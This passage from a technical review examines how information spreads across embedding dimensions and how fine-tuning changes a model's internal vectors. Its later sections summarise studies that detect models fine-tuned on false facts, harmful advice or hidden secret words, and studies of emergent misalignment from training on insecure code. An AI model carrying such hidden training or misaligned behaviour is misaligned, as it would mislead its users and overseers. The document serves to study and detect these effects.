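A harsher version of the test did much more damage to fine-tuned BERT. It sorted the embeddings into 27 clusters, centred each cluster separately, and deleted the 12 strongest directions within each. Fine-tuned BERT fell to 64.43, while pre-trained BERT rose to 74.01. Centring the clusters separately had already lowered the fine-tuned score to 80.10, probably because it moves all the clusters to the same place, which erases the differences between them. The further drop of almost 16 points is harder to interpret. The directions strongest within each cluster may matter a great deal, but deleting a different set in each cluster also distorts comparisons between words from different clusters.

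The experiment computed the PCA directions separately for each model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning added task information to directions that were already strong or strengthened directions that already held that information. Rajaee and Pilehvar leave both possibilities open.

They also asked whether fine-tuning works by making the embeddings more isotropic, meaning that they vary more equally in all directions. Their measure uses the sum

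F(u) = Σ exp(uᵀw),

taken over all embeddings w, for each principal direction u. Isotropy is the smallest F divided by the largest, so 1 is perfectly even. Suppose the embeddings take the values 3 and −3 equally often on one axis, and 0.1 and −0.1 on another. The exponentials average 10.07 on the first axis and 1.005 on the other, which gives an isotropy of 0.10.

Fine-tuning raised BERT's isotropy from 0.000011 to 0.0041, but the embeddings were still spread very unevenly. Deleting the 12 strongest directions of the fine-tuned model raised isotropy to 0.22 but lowered the score, so greater isotropy does not explain why the fine-tuned model is good at the task. Comparing isotropy before and after fine-tuning needs some care because the measure depends on the length of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding in the example above would lower its isotropy from 0.10 to 0.005 without changing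 any cosine similarity.

### Removing half of the raw dimensions

Takeshita and colleagues deleted randomly chosen raw dimensions from the embeddings of six contrastively trained encoders, which they tested on 14 retrieval tasks and 12 classification tasks. The retrieval score, nDCG@10, is based on the first ten documents a search returns and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top. The table shows the percentage of the full vector's score that remained with half as many numbers, either a random half of the raw dimensions (averaged over ten draws) or the stronger half of the principal components.

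| Encoder (full size) | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA half | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (768) | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever (768) | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large (1,024) | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral (4,096) | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM (384) | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
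| Sentence-T5 (768) | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

The losses were small except for Contriever's retrieval score, which fell by 12.7 percent, more than the paper's headline claim of losses under 10 percent. The ten random draws gave similar results. One would expect small losses if many dimensions each carried a little of the signal, as in the worked example, where any 512 of the 1,024 dimensions gave an error rate of only 1.7 percent.

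PCA did better than random deletion in 10 of the 12 comparisons, usually by a few points, but worse on retrieval with Contriever and E5-large. It was fitted on 20,000 sentences from a dataset about logical inference, so the strongest directions may not have been those that matter for retrieval. The standard PCA software also centres the embeddings, which changes cosine similarity.

These tests involve models whose training was complete. For the question of what fine-tuning does, a smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. Takeshita and colleagues trained BERT and the encoder of T5, another Google model, contrastively on sentence pairs and saved checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint they measured retrieval on 13 small datasets, using the full vector and then only its first half. (In their other tests, cutting off the end of the vector had much the same effect as deleting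 random dimensions.)

During training, T5's score with the full vector rose from about 0.22 to about 0.26, and BERT's rose from about 0.31 to 0.34. The half-size vectors improved at about the same rate. Their scores stayed within about 2 percent of the full-vector score in T5 and at about 95 to 98 percent of it in BERT, with no clear trend in these relative scores for either model. For each number of dimensions removed, the effect was also almost identical across three T5 models trained from different random seeds.

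If fine-tuning had spread the relevant information from a few raw dimensions to all of them, the share of performance that half the vector retains should have changed during training, rising if those few dimensions were mostly in the deleted half and falling if they were mostly in the retained half. The share stayed stable, which suggests that the information was already spread across the raw dimensions and that training improved both halves at about the same rate. Goworek and Dubossarsky's results with random dimensions suggest the same for word meaning. The main weakness of this evidence is that it can't rule out redistribution before the first saved checkpoint.

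### Three explanations that failed

Takeshita and colleagues used the same checkpoints to test two explanations for why the loss is so small. One is that the embeddings are not isotropic and so leave much of the space unused. The other is that the dimensions are correlated and so repeat one another. Training made the embeddings more isotropic and their dimensions less correlated, so under either explanation half-size vectors should have lost more as training went on.

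Isotropy was measured with a score based on distances between embeddings and with IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the covariance matrix with that of a perfectly even distribution. Both measures correlated only weakly with the share of performance retained, with absolute values of at most 0.47. The correlations all had the sign that the explanations require in T5 and the opposite sign in BERT.

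I would not treat this as a decisive refutation, 

because the experiment barely varied what it was testing. T5's IsoScore stayed between about 0.07 and 0.08, and the average correlation between its dimensions stayed close to 0.09. An average correlation can also miss redundancy completely. In the hypothetical embedding with ten copies of the verdict and ninety unrelated dimensions, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs of dimensions are correlated, for an average of 0.009, yet nine of the ten copies are superfluous.

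Isotropy is also limited here because rotating the axes doesn't change it, whereas the effect of deleting raw dimensions depends on the axes.

Takeshita and colleagues also tested whether random cuts do little harm because a few outlier dimensions carry all the useful information and most of them usually survive. They averaged the embeddings of all the search queries and counted a dimension as an outlier if its average was more than three standard deviations from the rest. Five of the encoders had between one and five outliers, and deleting them had no more effect than deleting the same number of other dimensions. E5-Mistral had 32, and deleting them raised its retrieval score to 0.651, compared with 0.626 after deleting 32 others. Rudman and colleagues did find label information in the outliers of fine-tuned classifiers, but they defined outliers by variance, so the two results don't conflict.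 A dimension with an extreme average but little variance affects every cosine similarity but does little to distinguish related texts from unrelated ones.

### Whether some dimensions do harm

Takeshita and colleagues propose that many dimensions lower performance. They deleted one dimension at a time and called a dimension "degrading" if the average score rose without it. By this definition, 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions are degrading for classification, and 498 of Contriever's 768 are degrading for retrieval. Deleting a random half of the vector would remove both helpful and harmful dimensions, leaving performance about the same.

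Removing a single dimension changes the scores very little, however. After single deletions, E5-large scored roughly between 0.7140 and 0.7146 on classification and between 0.575 and 0.578 on retrieval. The retrieval benchmark has about 50 queries in each of 13 datasets. If a query's only relevant document moves from second place to first, that query's score rises from 0.63 to 1, and the benchmark average rises by about 0.0006. Most of the "degrading" effects on retrieval are therefore no larger than the change produced when a few nearly tied documents swap places.

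If removing a dimension only reordered near-ties, it would raise the score about as often as it lowered it, and hundreds of dimensions would count as degrading by chance. The counts also vary considerably between benchmarks. MPNet has 595 degrading dimensions for retrieval and 246 for classification, while E5-large has more for classification than for retrieval.

Takeshita and colleagues report that some dimensions are degrading on several retrieval datasets, including more than 20 percent of MPNet's on five datasets, though none is degrading on all 13. Chance could produce the same pattern. If every dimension had a 40 percent chance of being degrading on each dataset, independently of the others, about 22 percent of dimensions would be degrading on exactly five datasets and almost none on all 13.

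Deleting many degrading dimensions together had a larger effect, raising Sentence-T5's retrieval score above that of the full vector. But the paper describes no separate set of queries for checking the choice of dimensions. Dimensions chosen because removing them helped on certain queries will tend to look harmful on those same queries.

In *Learning to Select*, Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026) come closest to a test on unseen data. They trained a small network to predict, from a query's embedding, which dimensions would best separate relevant documents from similar but irrelevant ones. On separate test queries, keeping only the top 30 percent of dimensions for each query beat the full vector in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and dataset. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.897 on a collection of scientific claims and from 0.681 to 0.696 on web search.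 Keeping the same leading dimensions for every query gained at most 0.018, even with the cut-off that scored best on the test data.

Some dimensions seem to hurt particular queries, but there is little sign that any fixed set hurts all queries. Part of the gain must come from the relevance labels used in training. An adapter that Wu and colleagues trained on the same kind of labels raised the score on scientific claims from 0.776 to 0.871 while keeping every dimension. The simpler explanation for Takeshita and colleagues' result is that each raw dimension contributes so little that half of them give nearly the same ranking as all of them.

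### Why contrastive training favours many directions

A classifier with K labels pushes embeddings along at most K − 1 directions. Contrastive training has no such limit, since it has to keep each text apart from a great many others. Zhou and Bach, in *Spread-Out Regularization in Matryoshka Text Embeddings*, use a common form of the loss for a query q, a matching passage p and non-matching passages n₁, n₂ and so on:

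ℓ = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / (e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q,nⱼ)/τ)) ].

Here s is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.1, a match with similarity 0.8 and a single non-match with similarity 0.6 give a loss of 0.13. Lowering the non-match's similarity to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.002. Pushing every text away from all the others uses up space in the embedding.

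Removing dimensions raises the minimum typical size of the cosine between random texts. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and lie in k dimensions, and let M be the average of xxᵀ over all embeddings x. The eigenvalues of M add up to 1, and the sum of their squares equals the average squared cosine over all pairs, counting each embedding paired with itself. That sum is smallest, at 1/k, when all k eigenvalues are equal. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between random texts therefore can't be much below 0.32 in 10 dimensions, but it can be as low as 0.036 in 768 dimensions if the embeddings use all directions equally.

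This is a reason to expect task information to spread across directions, but it spreads across raw dimensions for a different reason. Like XL-LEXEME's penalty, the loss depends only on angles, so it doesn't favor aligning useful directions with the raw axes. Nearly any direction chosen without regard to those axes has some weight on most of them.

Spreading embeddings out competes with keeping matching texts close together. Zhou and Bach tested this trade-off by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, with an extra penalty on the squared cosines between different texts. The retrieval score rose from 31.55 to 33.81, but the score for deciding whether two texts match fell from 73.46 to 72.12. In a simpler version of the experiment, the penalty's advantage on retrieval shrank from 7.4 points after one pass through the data to 2.6 after three. They did not treat the other passages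 in a batch as non-matches, as contrastive training usually does, so the penalty may help less in an ordinary training run.

### Classification needs far fewer dimensions than retrieval

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) compared four kinds of task in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. Four of their eight models read an instruction along with the text, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a review, and produce a different embedding for each instruction. The table gives the average scores they obtained for gte-Qwen2 using only the first dimensions of each embedding.

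| Dimensions kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.34 | 22.88 | 0.39 | 38.43 |
| 8 | 85.73 | 56.13 | 4.78 | 66.49 |
| 32 | 87.16 | 66.08 | 41.43 | 78.19 |
| 128 | 86.85 | 67.52 | 62.17 | 81.52 |
| 512 | 87.14 | 68.06 | 67.64 | 83.44 |
| 3,584 (all) | 87.15 | 68.40 | 69.22 | 84.76 |

Keeping only the first eight dimensions is almost enough for classification but nearly useless for retrieval. Random dimensions gave similar results, so the beginning of the vector isn't special. PCA helped at the smallest sizes, scoring 84.86 on classification with two components and 15.34 on retrieval with eight. At 128 dimensions, though, its retrieval score was 62.95, less than a point above that of the raw dimensions. Retrieval information is therefore spread out even along the directions with the most variance, not just along the raw axes.

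Some of the contrast between classification and retrieval comes from how they were tested. For classification, Tsukagoshi and Sasano trained a new classifier on the dimensions they kept, and it could put large weights on the useful ones. For retrieval, they used plain cosine similarity, which has no trained weights. Four of the five classification tasks also have only two labels, the easiest case to handle with few dimensions. Clustering, which uses distances without a trained classifier, falls between the two. This suggests that the difference between tasks is real but smaller than it looks in the table.

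Task instructions also affect how much performance is lost. Cutting gte-Qwen2, which takes an instruction, to 128 dimensions lowered its clustering score by only 0.8 points, while cutting E5-large, which takes none, to the same size lowered its score by about 13. An instruction presumably leads a model to devote more of the variation in its embeddings to the task, whereas E5-large has to use the same embedding for every task.

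To explain these differences, Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the embeddings lie. They used TwoNN, which divides each embedding's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the embeddings are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the share with a ratio above r is r^(−d). Half the ratios are therefore above 2 on a line but above only 1.03 in 22 dimensions, because distances to different neighbours become more alike as dimensions are added.

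For 10,000 Wikipedia texts, gte-Qwen2's intrinsic dimension was 22.0 with classification instructions, 10.8 with clustering instructions, and between 31.9 and 38.5 with retrieval or similarity instructions. IsoScore was about 0.005 for classification and clustering and about 0.08 for the others. Tsukagoshi and Sasano infer that classification and clustering embeddings tolerate the removal of more dimensions because they are more redundant.

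Intrinsic dimension can't be the whole explanation. In all five models compared, clustering had a lower intrinsic dimension than classification, yet truncation hurt clustering more. Intrinsic dimension also differs from the number of axes the data spans. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but span two axes, and a curve that winds through the space could span many more.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano found a relationship between isotropy and robustness to truncation, while Takeshita and colleagues found none. These results may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Takeshita and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and followed individual models whose isotropy changed very little. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared different instructions on different tasks. Isotropy and robustness may both depend on what the task requires, in which case they could vary together across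 tasks without one causing the other.

The version of SimCSE tested is BERT-large after contrastive training on a million Wikipedia sentences. Its embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of 27.0 and an IsoScore of 0.16, compared with 20.8 and 0.02 for BERT-large's CLS vector and 17.6 and 0.10 for its averaged word vectors. Contrastive training thus seems to spread embeddings over more directions, as expected from the cosine calculation, although the share of performance retained with half the raw dimensions need not change.

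Newer models show the same sensitivity in retrieval. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) shortened the embeddings of five models on a patent search task. The models kept 94 to 98 percent of their full scores at 512 dimensions, but only 62.5 to 80.4 percent at 64. This drop is a property of the trained models, not a mathematical necessity. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, so going from a million documents to a trillion would roughly double it.

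### Training the first dimensions to work alone

Anyone who plans to shorten embeddings can train for it. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, start from the observation that deep learning models "tend to diffuse 'information' across the entire representation vector". Their method, named after Russian nesting dolls, applies the training loss to several lengths of the same vector at once:

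total loss = Σ c_m · loss(W_m z₁:ₘ, y).

Here z₁:ₘ is the first m numbers of the embedding, W_m is a classifier for that length, y is the correct label, and c_m is the weight given to each length. In contrastive training, the loss compares the shortened vectors directly instead of using a classifier. With lengths of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, the first 64 numbers contribute to all five terms, while the last 256 contribute to only one. Unlike the ordinary contrastive loss, this loss changes if the axes are rotated, so it favors putting widely useful information in particular raw dimensions.

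Many recent encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding and Google's EmbeddingGemma, use Matryoshka training, but it is less clear whether they need it. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with and without the Matryoshka loss, keeping everything else the same. They then cut numbers off the end of each vector and tested the shortened vectors on retrieval and classification. The vectors from ordinary training did better in almost every comparison until about 80 percent of the numbers were gone, which leaves about 154 in a vector of 768. Past that point, Matryoshka training did better, and its advantage grew as more numbers were removed.

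The variance in the Matryoshka models was much higher in the first dimensions, so the training did move information there. Moderate cuts didn't require this, because any 300 or so dimensions of an ordinary model already hold enough information. Takeshita and colleagues also compared eight published encoders. Among those with about 4 billion parameters, the Matryoshka models were no more robust to losing dimensions at any length, though these models differ in many other ways. The paired models were small and trained on one fairly old type of data, so the 80 percent threshold may not hold for the largest encoders.

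Even with Matryoshka training, retrieval needs more dimensions than other tasks. In Zhou and Bach's model without the extra penalty, the first 64 of 768 dimensions kept 95 percent of the full score on sentence similarity and 84 percent on classification, but only 32 percent on retrieval.

Another option is to change the axes without changing the encoder. In *AdaWidth*, Yang and Zhao (2026) trained a rotation on labelled queries to move useful directions to the front of the vector. The rotation did not change similarities between full vectors. The retrieval score of the shortened vectors rose from 0.403 to 0.612, averaged over five encoders, six tasks and lengths from 64 to 256.

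Yang and Zhao built the rotation out of reflections, each of which flips the embedding along one learned direction. In a separate comparison, eight reflections scored 0.572 and 64 scored 0.577. A product of eight reflections changes an embedding only within an eight-dimensional subspace, so most of the gain came from repositioning a few directions.

### Losses that averages hide

Nearly all the results so far are averages over tasks or texts, and similar averages can hide very different damage. For example, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed half the dimensions of the final internal vector in two text-generating models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that chooses the next word. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama fell from 68.1 percent to about 58, while Qwen fell only from 71.8 to 70.9. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require worked solutions, both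 fell from about 76 percent to under 5.

Small errors have many chances to accumulate in a worked solution. A model that chose an acceptable next word 97 percent of the time would get through 100 words without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time. The scores on a third test, SQuAD v2, misleadingly show almost no loss. Both halved models scored exactly 50.07, the same score a model would get by never answering, because 50.07 percent of the questions in the standard evaluation set have no answer.

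Averaging over texts can also hide the effects of removing dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) finds that retrieval improves with embedding size according to a power law, with diminishing returns. It suggests that the common features of language fit into relatively few dimensions and that additional dimensions mainly represent rare features, which hardly affect average scores. If so, shortening an embedding would mainly degrade the embeddings of unusual texts.

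In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) used PCA to reduce the 384-dimensional embeddings of a small encoder. For each query in a collection of scientific claims, they measured the damage by comparing the ten nearest documents before and after the reduction.

| Dimensions kept (of 384) | Average change in nDCG@10 | Nearest documents replaced |
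|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.034 | 22% |
| 32 | −0.192 | 51% |

An average loss of 0.034 over 300 queries could come from a slight decline on every query, or from ten queries going from a perfect result to complete failure. The share of documents replaced shows that the results changed much more than the average score suggests. Not all of these changes were harmful, since a replacement may be as relevant as the document it displaced.

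The loss of neighbours was partly predictable. In all eight combinations of encoder and truncation method that Loganathan and colleagues tested, a text or word kept more of its neighbours if more of its squared length lay in the retained dimensions, and also if its closest neighbours were clearly closer to it than the next-closest. It is less certain whether such measures can predict failed searches. At 32 dimensions, queries in crowded regions of the space lost less retrieval quality on the scientific claims, but this did not hold on a medical collection with a different encoder.

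There is not yet a good way to give more dimensions to the texts that need them. Loganathan and colleagues gave 128 dimensions to the queries they expected to be fragile and 32 to the rest, and the result was 0.062 worse than giving every query 80. Yang and Zhao's method, which uses more dimensions when a query's first ranking looks unstable, raised the average score slightly, from 0.6121 with a fixed length to 0.6134.

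## Comparing a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning

Keep-only and removal tests score embeddings on a task. Researchers can also measure what fine-tuning changed without scoring anything. They run the same text through the original model and the fine-tuned one, take the internal vector at the same layer and token position in each, and subtract:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original.

The result is called the activation difference. The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so a given raw dimension normally keeps its role. De Varda and colleagues found that even the best-matched raw dimensions of two separately trained models are only weakly correlated. Most research on activation differences concerns the residual stream of text-generating models, so its results may not carry over exactly to sentence embeddings.

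### The average change and the variation around it

Suppose fine-tuning changes a two-number vector by (3, 1) for half of all texts and by (3, −1) for the other half. The average difference is (3, 0), a shift that every text shares. PCA begins by centring the differences, which subtracts this shift and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its first component is therefore the second axis, and it explains 100 percent of the variance. But the full size of the change is

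average of ‖Δ‖² = ‖average of Δ‖² + total variance of Δ,

which here is 10 = 9 + 1. The component that explains all the variance accounts for only a tenth of the change.

The average change can miss just as much. If fine-tuning moves the vectors for favourable reviews by (3, 0) and those for unfavourable reviews by (−3, 0), the average over equal numbers of each is zero, but the first principal component of the changes captures all of the movement. We would expect a similar pattern when a model learns to separate two equally common labels.

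*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to a model's internal vectors for the same problem written in several languages. Averaging the differences between these vectors mainly shows stable offsets between languages, whereas PCA of the centred differences mainly shows the directions along which individual translations vary.

The balance between the two parts varies by model. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) measured it in two fine-tuned image generators by replacing the learned change with its average over inputs. The average closed 62.5 percent of the mean squared gap between the original and fine-tuned outputs in one model and 30.8 percent in the other.

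### What the average change reveals

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether the average activation difference alone shows what a model was fine-tuned on. They examined 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

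The researchers ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They computed the differences between the models' middle-layer activations and averaged them separately for each of the first five token positions. To interpret an average, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the model's internal vectors while the model was generating text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "culinary", and adding the average made the model give baking instructions when asked for a joke. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the kind of model.

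They then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences, no extra prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Average differences, 5 extra prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 extra prompts | 39% | 1% |

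The average change can be easy to interpret even if it is a small part of the total change. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every text's vector by the same vector of length 1, and also moves each one by 10 in a random direction. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random movements to about 0.1, so the shared shift stands out, although it makes up only about 1 percent of the mean squared change. The study therefore shows that narrow fine-tuning puts some task information into a constant shift, but it does not show that most of the information is there.

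Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If all the training documents concern cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making cake-related text more likely. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference between the two models' vectors with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, so the shift had been making those two worse at predicting such text. In the third, a Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing the components along other directions had a similar effect.

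Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 samples of ordinary text weakened it substantially, and with 40,000 samples the agent's average grade was below 2 in every setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably in a small Llama model. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback.

Among broader kinds of fine-tuning, training a model for general chat produced little or no constant shift, and adapting vision-language models to a specialist domain produced a partial one. A strong constant shift therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of fine-tuning. It seems to depend on the training data sharing one subject.

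### How the change varies by layer

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied the other part of the change, the variation around the average. He fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been trained to follow instructions, separately on four tasks:

- judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI)
- school mathematics (GSM8K)
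- responding to harmful requests (WildJailbreak)
- calling software tools

Each of the first three tasks had 2,000 training examples and 100 test texts. Tool calling had only 50 and 13.

Chopra collected activation differences at up to 2,000 token positions in the test texts, centred them, and computed their principal components. He flagged a component if moving the original vectors along it switched unusually many features on or off in a sparse autoencoder (explained below). The table gives the share of variance explained by the largest flagged component.

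| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.69% | 32.59% |
| GSM8K | 67.95% | 17.23% |
| WildJailbreak | 89.29% | 20.32% |
| Tool calling | 74.77% | 17.73% |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning makes broad, low-dimensional changes in early layers and more distributed changes in later ones. The contrast is large and appears in all four tasks. Still, a component with 17 percent of the variance has far more than an even share, which would be less than 0.1 percent for each of the 1,152 directions.

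The layer 7 figures might also come from a few unusual tokens. If 20 of the 2,000 positions moved by 20 units in the same direction, and the remaining variation had a total variance of 1, that direction would explain about 80 percent of the variance. Very early tokens can behave this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) excluded them from a similar analysis of a larger Gemma model because their vectors sometimes spiked in size. Repeating Chopra's analysis without the first few tokens would show whether they account for the figures.

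The change is also larger at layer 22. After MultiNLI training, the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned vectors was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. If the two vectors have equal length, they differ by about 9 percent of that length at the first similarity and 28 percent at the second. Some growth with depth is expected because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference at layer 22 combines the effects of changed weights in all the layers up to that point. This may also be why the difference covers more directions at layer 22.

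*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a much larger model. The researchers trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They then reconstructed the activation difference for each unrelated question from the average difference on the training prompts plus the leading principal components of those differences. With 128 components, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real difference at the last token of the prompt. Without the average, 128 random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would give about 0.16.

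The reconstructions were consistently better at layer 32 than at layer 64, the last layer. They improved steadily as the number of components rose from 1 to 128, so the change involved more than a handful of directions. Adding only the average difference moved the vectors for unrelated questions closer to their fine-tuned positions at layer 32, but not always at layer 64. All the models came from one family and had been trained on harmful or insecure material, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary tasks.

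The layers that change can also depend on the task. In BERT, Merchant and colleagues found that training on grammatical structure reconfigured most of the model, while training on MultiNLI or question answering involved much shallower changes. Fine-tuning also had a weaker effect on sentences from outside the training domain. This is compatible with the traces Minder and colleagues found in unrelated text, because a weak shift can still be readable after averaging.

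### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

PCA can find at most as many axes as the vector has dimensions, but a model may represent more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, each property, or feature, has its own direction, and the directions need not be perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A text with only the first feature then has a value of 1 along that feature's direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the first feature. This works as long as few features are active at once.

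A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. In the basic version Chopra describes, it turns an internal vector x into a much longer list of feature values c, then rebuilds x from them:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the rows of M form a dictionary of directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. The SAEs Chopra used also set a feature to zero if its value fell below a learned threshold. The largest had 262,144 features for vectors of 1,152 numbers.

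He passed the original and fine-tuned vectors through the same SAE, which Google had trained on the original model, and compared the two lists of feature values.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw similarity, layer 7 | SAE similarity, layer 7 | Raw similarity, layer 22 | SAE similarity, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
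| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's results table gives 0.557, but its introduction gives 0.509.) Chopra takes the gap as evidence that meaning changes substantially even though the raw vectors appear stable.

Raw cosine similarity can hide changes in a vector's smaller coordinates. If a vector changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the similarity is 0.99, even though every coordinate except the large first one has changed. Outlier dimensions that take nearly the same large value for every text would have this effect.

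An SAE can also exaggerate a change. Suppose two features have thresholds of 1, and fine-tuning moves their values before thresholding from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The cosine similarity between these pairs is 0.995, but after thresholding they become (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), and the similarity drops to 0. If the two features mean nearly the same thing, as can happen in a very large dictionary, hardly any meaning has changed. The dictionary may also fit the fine-tuned vectors less well, since it was trained only on the original ones.

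As Chopra argues, any change in the SAE's output must reflect a real change in the model because the SAE is frozen, but the size of the output change also depends on the SAE's dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows how much dictionaries can differ. It translated features between SAEs trained from different random seeds, then checked how well the translation reproduced a graph of the features' effects. Matching each feature to a single counterpart reproduced about 25 percent of the graph, measured by squared size, and combining up to 32 counterparts reproduced 57 percent.

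Chopra's figures suggest that the SAE detects something the raw similarity misses. At layer 13, between 400 and 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the raw similarity barely moved, from 0.993 to 0.992, while the SAE similarity fell from 0.924 to 0.830. The texts and the dictionary were the same throughout, so the size of the raw change alone can't explain the fall. It is unknown how much of the gap at layer 22 comes from the dictionary. One could estimate this by applying random changes of the same size to the original vectors and passing the changed vectors through the SAE, or by repeating the comparison with an SAE trained on both models. The paper reports neither test, though the gap persisted with two smaller dictionaries.

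Chopra has weaker evidence for his claim that safety training is unusual in acting mainly on early layers. He bases it on WildJailbreak flipping 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his procedure lists the ten most affected features for each flagged component, so these totals show only that he flagged three components at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### From changed weights to changed vectors

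Fine-tuning acts on weights, and a small or simple change in the weights need not produce a small or simple change in the embeddings. The clearest case is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so for an input x the layer's output changes by

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_r(a_r·x),

where the bs are the columns of B and the as are the rows of A. Whatever the input, this change lies within the r directions b₁ to b_r. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA in these terms, as fixed directions whose strengths depend on the input.

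The actual change can use far fewer than r directions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with r = 64 on tasks such as inferring which real city a codename refers to, given that city's distances from other cities. In one set of experiments, they altered only one layer. They took the vectors that the update added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs. On three of their four tasks, nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the update moved the model's internal vectors along a single line.

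They extracted this line both as the first principal component of the added vectors and as their average after scaling each to length 1. Adding either vector to the original model, with no other change, reproduced some of the behavior learned in fine-tuning, though less reliably than LoRA itself. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out.

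Such a line may not be the only place the information could go. When Wang and colleagues trained a single added vector directly, it did at least as well as LoRA on the same three tasks. But on a task about identifying mathematical functions, training from different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

The limit of r directions applies only to the immediate output of the altered layer. Suppose an update adds (1, 1) to every vector and the next step is a ReLU. The update moves a text at (1, −2) to (2, −1), so its ReLU output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). It moves a text at (−2, 1) to (−1, 2), so that output changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The update had one direction, but after the ReLU the first text changes only in the first coordinate and the second text only in the second. A transformer has many nonlinear steps, and LoRA usually alters many layers,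 so the final embedding can change in far more than r directions.

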